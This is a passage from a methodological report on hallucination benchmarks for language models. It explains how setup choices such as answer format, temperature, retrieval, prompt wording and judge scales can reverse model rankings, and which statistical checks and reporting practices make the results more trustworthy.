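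The low scores with digits probably have little to do with knowledge, since the questions and options were the same. The program allowed each reply only eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no valid digit, so a model that began with an introductory phrase could reach the limit before giving its answer. Parupudi recorded how many replies the program could not read but left it to future work to separate these from wrong answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the change in ranking comes from the models' answers and how much from their format.

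### How far this applies to hallucination

Most of Parupudi's questions do not specifically test hallucination. Three of the four benchmarks, ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, cover science, academic subjects and everyday situations. Only TruthfulQA, which supplies 679 of the 3,679 questions, concerns common false beliefs. No question has an option to abstain, so a model that does not know the answer has to guess or give a reply that counts as wrong.

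Parupudi repeated the analysis without TruthfulQA. The number of first-place models fell from four to three, and the average correlation barely changed, to 0.41. The paper gives no ranking for TruthfulQA alone, but Parupudi released the result for every question, so anyone could calculate one.

In Parupudi's version of TruthfulQA, the right answer always came first in the reference setup. The weakest model, llama3.2-3b, scored 19 points higher in that order than when the right answer came last, while ten of the other models scored lower with the right answer first. An evaluator who used only the original order would have interpreted llama3.2-3b's preference for the first option as resistance to false beliefs.

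The experiment also leaves out several choices that affect hallucination rates. Parupudi did not vary temperature, supply documents or let the models search the web, and the limit of eight tokens left no room for reasoning. The results show that reasonable choices of format and scoring can reorder models, but not how often this happens when a judge checks long answers for false claims.

### Evidence that rankings hold

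Some differences between models are too large for an ordinary change of setup to reverse. In Roig's test with 32,000 tokens of documents, overall accuracy ranged from 24.8% to 97.4% across 35 models. Changing the temperature typically moved a single model's accuracy by about 2 points. Roig also ran seven models on two types of chip, and each model's accuracy differed by less than 1 point between them.

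MiniMax M2.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and MiniMax M2 ranked second, third and fourth, with scores between 95.2% and 96.0%, so a change of temperature could easily reorder them. DeepSeek V3.1 had the fourth-lowest fabrication rate on one platform, but its rate on the other would have put it eighth. Roig attributes the higher rate to a different software version.

Document length changed the order much more. Eleven models were tested with both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents. When they are ranked by their lowest fabrication rate at each length, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.3. GLM 4.6 fell from a tie for first place to last. Qwen3 4B rose from seventh to second because its rate stayed near 26% while most other models' rates rose. Even without GLM 4.6, the correlation is only 0.56. The number of retrieved documents an evaluator puts in the prompt therefore influences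 which model ranks first.

Temperature made little difference in HalluHard. Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7-thinking at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, and its average hallucination rate stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate varied just as little. The two models were about 17 points apart, so temperature didn't affect their order. But DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 76.8%, close enough to GLM's that even a change this small could change their order.

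The most direct measurement of temperature's effect on a ranking comes from a test of values, not facts. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices and scored how often each model chose the secular option over the religious one, or personal freedom over obedience. It also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at their developers' recommended temperatures, in addition to temperature 0.

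The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings. The comparisons of topics and roles use different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not reach a correlation of 1. The values in brackets are the researchers' estimates of the highest correlation they could expect.

| What changed | Freedom or obedience | Secular or religious |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
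| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic of the scenario | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| The model's role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

Temperature barely changed the ranking of models. The model's role had the largest effect relative to the maximum possible. In different roles, the model gave advice, acted itself, chose on someone's behalf or judged another person's behaviour. T-Lite, one of the Russian models tested, ranked 19th on the freedom scale in one role and fourth in another.

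These results probably understate how much temperature could matter for hallucination. The models only had to choose between two options, and at temperature 0 a typical model repeated its choice about 99.5% of the time. Didenko and colleagues also averaged at least 30 replies per scenario, which removes most of the randomness that sampling adds. A hallucination test may score only one long answer per question.

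Didenko and colleagues did not reword their prompts, and the earlier research they describe found mixed results on whether rewording changes the ranking of models. One team tried 100 prompt templates on MMLU. Scores within a subject typically varied by about 10 points between the best and worst template, but the ranking of models averaged over subjects stayed largely the same. Mizrahi and colleagues found that in 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of equivalent prompts produced negatively correlated rankings.

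Averaging may explain the difference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) studied four models and found that 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from particular pairings of wording and example. Much of this variation cancels out when results are averaged over a broad test, as it did in the tests by Ganesh and colleagues.

When a change of setup shifts most of a model's answers in the same direction, averaging over more questions does not remove the shift. Digit labels had this effect in Parupudi's experiment. Web search and mitigation prompts can have it too, so they could reverse the order of two models even in averages over hundreds of answers.

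### The fixed setups of hallucination leaderboards

Public leaderboards usually test every model in one main setup. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, runs a leaderboard that tests models on summarising articles. The table compares the setup in the leaderboard's launch announcement with those of HalluHard and the original AA-Omniscience.

| | Vectara's leaderboard | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard |
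|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Answer short factual questions | Hold a three-turn conversation |
| Sampling | No temperature given | One run per question | Temperature 0 for most models, defaults for GPT and Gemini |
| Prompt | Use only the article, in at most 20% of its length | Give only the answer, and prefer admitting ignorance to a wrong answer | Cite sources for factual claims |
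| Sources and tools | The article | None | None, or web search |
| Judge | Vectara's HHEM model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini with web search |
| Results under other setups | None | Repeated runs for a sample of models | Search, temperature and reasoning effort, for two models each |

HalluHard shows why researchers cannot always use the same temperature for every model. OpenAI does not let users set the temperature of the GPT models in the test, and Google advises keeping Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. Fan and colleagues therefore used the defaults for both. The choice of temperature probably matters less than the use of search, since it had little effect on the two models they varied it for.

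Vectara's judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The announcement gives no results for any other cut-off. If one model's summaries mostly score just above 0.5 and another's score near 0 or near 1, a higher cut-off could reverse their ranking.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%. This cutoff limits the effect of refusals but does not remove it. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 8 of 100 articles. If it refuses five of those eight, its rate falls from 8% to 3 out of 95, or about 3%. The best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%, so refusals could noticeably affect the top of the ranking.

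The announcement breaks down the results by subject, difficulty and article length, and hallucination rates generally rose with length. These breakdowns show how a model performs on different articles under the same instructions, but not how it would perform under different ones. Vectara also changed the prompt when it replaced the articles from its earlier leaderboard, so harder articles may not fully explain the higher rates on the new version, although they are the more likely cause.

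The same models can also rank differently on different leaderboards. When Vectara launched the new version of its leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3.2 was close behind the leader, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both had rates above 10%. In HalluHard without search, DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated more than either of them, at 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. The rate was 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 71.8% without reasoning and 64.8% with it for GPT-5.

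The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their prompts and judges, so comparing their rankings doesn't isolate the effect of setup. Vectara gives the model a text to summarise and checks whether the summary is supported by it. HalluHard, when run without search, requires the model to recall both a fact and its source. A model can be good at summarising faithfully and poor at recall, so a company choosing a model to summarise its own documents would learn more from Vectara's ranking than from HalluHard's.

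## Checks that a hallucination evaluation should include

The easiest check is to rerun the same test without changing anything. Later checks vary the setup, the judge or the analysis.

### Repeating runs, even at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but sometimes it doesn't. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

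A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added to compute token scores. The scores then differ slightly between runs. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators that outputs vary at temperature 0 for reasons such as batching.

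The variation is small for short answers, such as the two-option choices in Didenko and colleagues' test of values. It is larger for long answers because each additional token is another chance for a change. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would diverge somewhere, although many of the changes would not affect a fact.

Switching providers can matter more. *The Quine Test* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of short statements, and the majority votes of the same model version from two providers matched on 92.5% of the choices. Majority votes remove much of the random variation, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how the providers run the model. The gap between Roig's two servers at temperature 0 also suggests this.

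Repeating the test keeps an evaluator from mistaking a lucky run for a better model. Three runs cost three times as much as one.

### How precise the rate is

If a model hallucinates on a share p of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A hallucination rate of 30% measured on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the rate, from roughly 25% to 35%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

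How much repeated runs narrow the interval depends on how the model fails. Suppose two models both have a hallucination rate of 30%. The steady model hallucinates every time on 18% of the questions, half the time on 24%, and never on the rest. The variable model hallucinates half the time on 60% of the questions and never on the rest. With k runs per question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{W}{k}\right)}$$

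Here B is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. For the steady model, B is 0.15 and W is 0.06. For the variable model, B is 0.06 and W is 0.15. An evaluator who doesn't need to generalize beyond these 300 questions can leave out B.

| Model | Runs per question | 95% interval, all similar questions | 95% interval, these 300 questions |
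|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | ±5.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| Steady | 3 | ±4.7 points | ±1.6 points |
| Variable | 1 | ±5.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Variable | 3 | ±3.8 points | ±2.5 points |

Additional runs improve the estimate much more for the variable model than for the steady one. For the steady model, adding new questions would be more useful, unless the evaluator cares only about the existing questions.

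The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its report AI 800-3 from February 2026. It calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most readers of a hallucination rate want to know about questions they might ask, so the wider interval is usually the right one.

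Separating the two kinds of variance also shows differences between tasks with similar average scores. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. One asked questions about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. Models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than they did each logic question, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table task.

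The simple standard-error formula fails on small tests. If a model makes no errors on 50 questions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true error rate of 6% would also make no errors about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that intervals based on this formula usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact or Bayesian intervals avoid the problem with no extra effort.

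### Comparing models question by question

Two models tested on the same questions usually hallucinate on many of the same ones, so an evaluator can detect smaller differences by comparing their results question by question. Suppose model A hallucinates on 90 of 300 questions and model B on 75, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the gap has a margin of error of ±7 points and could easily be due to chance.

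Suppose that both models failed 70 of those questions, only A failed another 20, and only B failed another 5. The 70 shared failures don't help show which model is better, so only the other 25 matter. The margin shrinks to ±3.2 points, and the gap is probably real. If the models had shared only 30 failures, the split would be 60 to 45 and the margin ±6.7 points, so pairing would have barely reduced the margin.

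*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for measuring differences between two models and for planning how large a test must be. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) reports that, in paired comparisons covering millions of answers, generating a new answer to the same question typically caused more variation than the choice of questions. Repeated runs may therefore help more in comparing two models than in estimating one model's rate.

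Pairing requires no new answers, but the evaluator must keep the result for every question. A published average is not enough.

### Several claims from one answer

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a model that misidentifies a court case will probably get several details of it wrong. If each answer or conversation supplies m claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

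$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

A HalluHard conversation can supply 15 claims, so 100 conversations can supply 1,500. If the hallucination rate is 30% and the claims are independent, the 95% margin of error is ±2.3 points. If claims within the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 3.8 times as large and the margin grows to ±4.5 points. The 1,500 claims then give about the same precision as 395 independent ones.

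Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper recommends clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions, and reports that they can be more than three times as large as simple standard errors on popular tests. Questions can be related because they concern the same passage or come from one template. For HalluHard, each group should be a whole conversation, since models repeat their earlier mistakes in later turns. This correction requires no new data, but it may show that a test needs more conversations.

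### Temperature, documents and wording

Error bars describe the uncertainty under one setup. To learn whether the rate depends on that setup, an evaluator has to change it.

A reasonable minimum is to test each model at the developer's default temperature and one other value. The second value shows whether the developer's choice of default explains a model's advantage, though testing both doubles the number of answers. If a developer fixes the temperature, the evaluator can vary reasoning effort instead, which may well matter more.

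To measure the effect of retrieval, the evaluator should test the model closed-book (without documents), then separately with sufficient, irrelevant and incorrect texts. Without these separate conditions, errors caused by a poor search engine can be mistaken for errors caused by the model. Preparing the texts takes the most work, since 300 questions need 900 texts, and someone has to confirm that each sufficient text contains the answer and each irrelevant one does not.

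A model with live web search might find the benchmark's answers online. NAAIMES suggests turning off internet access where it isn't essential. Testing web search requires that access, so the evaluator should search the logs for visits to pages that reproduce the questions.

An evaluation should ask each question in several equivalent wordings, so that the measured rate depends less on any one phrasing. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. It measured how reliably a model's results show which questions are hard for it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Results from a single combination scored at most 0.65 for any model, while results averaged over all 32 scored at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

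Five wordings might be enough for some models. If the variation between wordings were independent, averaging five would raise reliability from 0.65 to 0.90, but from 0.30 to only 0.68. Someone also has to check the meaning of the new wordings. People rejected 2% to 8% of the paraphrases in the test by Faghih and colleagues, which would amount to 24 to 96 faulty items in a set with four paraphrases for each of 300 questions.

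An evaluation should pair each false-premise question with a matched true-premise question, so that a model can't score well by doubting every premise. Running 100 pairs three times with a mitigation prompt and three times without one adds 1,200 answers.

An evaluator who tries several mitigation prompts should choose between them on one set of questions and report the chosen prompt's hallucination rate on another. Suppose ten prompts all have a true rate of 30%. If their results on 300 questions varied independently, the best of the ten would have a measured rate of about 26% by chance. NAAIMES calls failing to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result, although a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

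### A full design and how to cut it

Suppose an evaluator tests two temperatures, three document conditions (none, sufficient and incorrect) and five wordings, and runs each combination three times. For one model, that makes 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 90 runs per question, or 27,000 answers for 300 questions. If the judge checks five claims per answer, it makes 135,000 decisions.

Screening one factor at a time requires far fewer settings than testing every combination. The evaluator starts from a baseline, such as the default temperature, no documents and the original wording, then adds one setting that changes only the temperature, two that change only the documents and four that change only the wording. Including the baseline, that makes eight settings.

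| Design | Runs per question | Answers for 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, three repeats | 90 | 27,000 |
| One factor at a time, three repeats | 24 | 7,200 |
| The same, then every combination of documents and wording | 48 | 14,400 |
| Six random combinations per question, one run each | 6 | 1,800 |

Screening can't detect interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, rewording a question could make a search engine return worse documents.

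| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 30% | 31% |
| Retrieved documents | 15% | 28% |

An evaluator who starts from the top left cell and changes one setting at a time finds that the new wording raises the hallucination rate by 1 point and that adding documents lowers it by 15. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 16% with both changes, but the true rate is 28%. The evaluator would conclude that wording hardly matters, although it nearly doubles the rate for anyone who uses retrieval. Starting with retrieval as the baseline would have revealed this effect, so the baseline should be the setup that most users have.

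A ranking reversal is also an interaction between the model and the setup, so screening a single model can't show whether a ranking will hold. *Measured or Real?* found that the largest source of variation differed between models. A factor that hardly affects one model may therefore matter a great deal for another. Running the eight settings on every model, perhaps with fewer questions, is safer than screening one model thoroughly and assuming that the others behave the same way.

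The last design in the table of costs keeps some information about interactions. Each of the 30 combinations gets about 60 answers, and each pairing of a document condition with a wording gets about 120. That is enough to detect large effects averaged over questions, but far too few to estimate effects on any one question.

Analysing such data calls for a mixed model, a form of regression that allows each question its own difficulty. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used mixed models for a design that combined web search with another factor and repeated runs, and it tested the interaction between the two factors directly. It also corrected its main tests for the number of comparisons. That correction matters here too, because an evaluator who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm even if no setting has any effect.

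### Checking the judge

A judge's mistakes distort low rates more than high ones. If a judge catches a share s of real hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of sound answers, a true rate of p appears as

$$sp+f(1-p)$$

If a judge catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 8% of the rest, a model with a true hallucination rate of 5% has a measured rate of 12.1%, and most of its flagged answers contain no hallucination. A model with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 16.2%, so it appears to hallucinate only about a third more often than the first model, when it actually does so twice as often.

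Overall agreement with human graders can hide this. On the first model's answers, the judge would agree with a perfect human grader 92% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer would agree 95% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish s and f separately. They should also estimate both for each model and condition, because a judge that is stricter with one model's style can change the ranking.

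NAAIMES advises checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses human verdicts on a sample to estimate the judge's average error and correct the result for the full set. These checks take human time, and even with 200 checked answers, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

A second judge from another developer can reveal errors that only the first one makes. Kulkarni and colleagues found that automatic measures of hallucination agreed poorly with one another, so the choice of judge may matter as much as any setting. Running the second judge on a sample of answers is usually enough to see whether the ranking of models changes. Two judges can make the same mistakes, though, so their agreement doesn't replace the human check.

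The scoring scale can also affect the verdict. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales with the same criteria. They then converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of the scores differed from the score on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

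The table gives the share that differed by more than 10 points on tests of mathematics (MATH-500), expert science (GPQA) and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

| Scale | MATH-500 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| 0 to 1 | 9.0% | 20.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 8.8% | 22.5% | 36.4% |

Unusual scales caused the most problems because the judge tended to give certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers a score of 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% the maximum. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the disagreement on MATH-500 from 64.8% to 3.2% for the 6.2–7.2 scale. It helped much less on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies, where disagreement fell from 97.1% to 71.6%.

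Few evaluators would choose such a scale, and ordinary scales affected the results less. Changing from 0–5 to 0–10 or 0–100 moved the average on each of six benchmarks by at most 4.1 points. Some of the disagreement on individual answers may also come from rounding. If a judge uses whole numbers, each step on the 0–5 scale equals 20 points out of 100, so an answer that deserves 91 has to get 80 or 100.

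Changing the scale a judge model uses can change its scores, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When Kim and colleagues switched from a 0–5 scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. This matters most for evaluators who use a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts, because a change of scale can move an answer near the cut-off to the other side. However, none of the benchmarks they used measures hallucination, where judges often give a plain yes or no.

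An evaluator can regrade a few hundred stored answers on a second scale without rerunning the tested models. Grading the same answers twice on the original scale would show how much of the change in grades comes from the judge's ordinary variation.

### What to publish

Readers can only interpret a hallucination rate if they know how the evaluator produced it. The essential details are the model version, provider, date, sampling settings, reasoning effort, exact prompts, any supplied documents and the judge's instructions. NAAIMES also recommends recording the code version and keeping full logs of the model's and the judge's output.

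An evaluation should report the numbers of correct answers, partly correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each condition, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Results for each question let others make paired comparisons and find faulty questions. Later models may train on published questions, so an evaluator can identify questions by number in the results and publish only a sample of them.

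A hallucination evaluation should label its error bars as standard errors or confidence intervals. A bar of one standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will be too confident. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* finds that most developers' error bars lack a clear label. It also notes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

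Ranks have uncertainty too. To estimate it for a 300-question test, evaluators can draw 300 questions from the test at random, allowing repeats, rank the models on that sample, and do this 1,000 times. If a model ranks between second and fifth in 95% of the samples, the leaderboard should list it as "2–5". *Don't Pass@𝑘* describes a Bayesian method that ranks models from repeated trials and flags ties that the data cannot resolve.

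These ranges reflect only chance variation under one setup. In Parupudi's harness study, four different models ranked first on the same questions, depending on the setup, so the evaluator should also publish each model's best and worst rank across the setups tested.

### Official guidance and Humanity's First Exam

Official guidance supports most of the statistical checks but contains less about varying the setup. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of its voluntary guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising a result beyond its intended scope.

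Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, whereas the NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task. They also want evaluators to vary the wording and the environment systematically. In their tests of 14 models as agents, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Those tests didn't measure hallucination, but they give a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

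NIST's AI 800-3 is more precise about uncertainty, but it divides variance into differences between questions and differences within the same question. If every run uses the same prompt and documents, neither component includes the effect of changing them. An evaluator could follow the statistical advice and still publish a narrow interval around a rate that would change by 20 percentage points with another prompt.

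Google's new benchmark includes two of these checks in its score, repeated tries and prompt variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. They tested 18 models and compared accuracy on a single try with the share of families in which a model succeeded consistently across both repeats and variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score.

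Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The measured average is close to that, so these models' failures seem to be spread over many families rather than concentrated in a few. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The benchmark measures correctness, but a hallucination test could use the same structure and report the share of questions on which a model never hallucinates across a fixed number of runs and wordings. Like any worst-case rate, this share is meaningful only when reported with the number of runs and wordings. Kelly and colleagues also released only about 20% of their prompts, which limits the risk that future models will train on the rest.

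### The case for one fixed setup

Some evaluators have good reasons to keep a single setup. If every model gets the same prompt and settings, nobody can accuse the evaluator of choosing conditions that favour one of them. Results from different months remain comparable, and a small organisation can afford to test many models. NAAIMES itself lists comparability and cost control among its principles, but does not specify which checks an evaluator with little money should prioritise.

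But testing every model under identical conditions is not always fair. NAAIMES separates how answers are scored, which should always be the same for every model, from how models produce them, which should depend on the purpose of the test. If a prompt works well for one model and poorly for another, the results partly reflect the prompt. Evaluators can use several setups and still compare models, as long as they test every model with all of them.

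Testing a model under several setups does not have to cost more than testing it under one. An evaluator who can afford 3,000 answers per model could ask 3,000 questions once, which gives a margin of ±1.6 points for a rate of 30%. Asking 500 questions under six setups costs about the same and widens the margin to at most ±4 points. That loss of precision is small compared with the variation a single setup would miss, since even the steadiest model in the harness study varied by 18 points between setups.

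A fixed setup is still the better choice for a company that wants to know how a model will perform in one product, with one prompt and one document collection. The company should test that setup with as many questions as it can. A public leaderboard has no single setup to copy, since its readers will use the models in many different ways.
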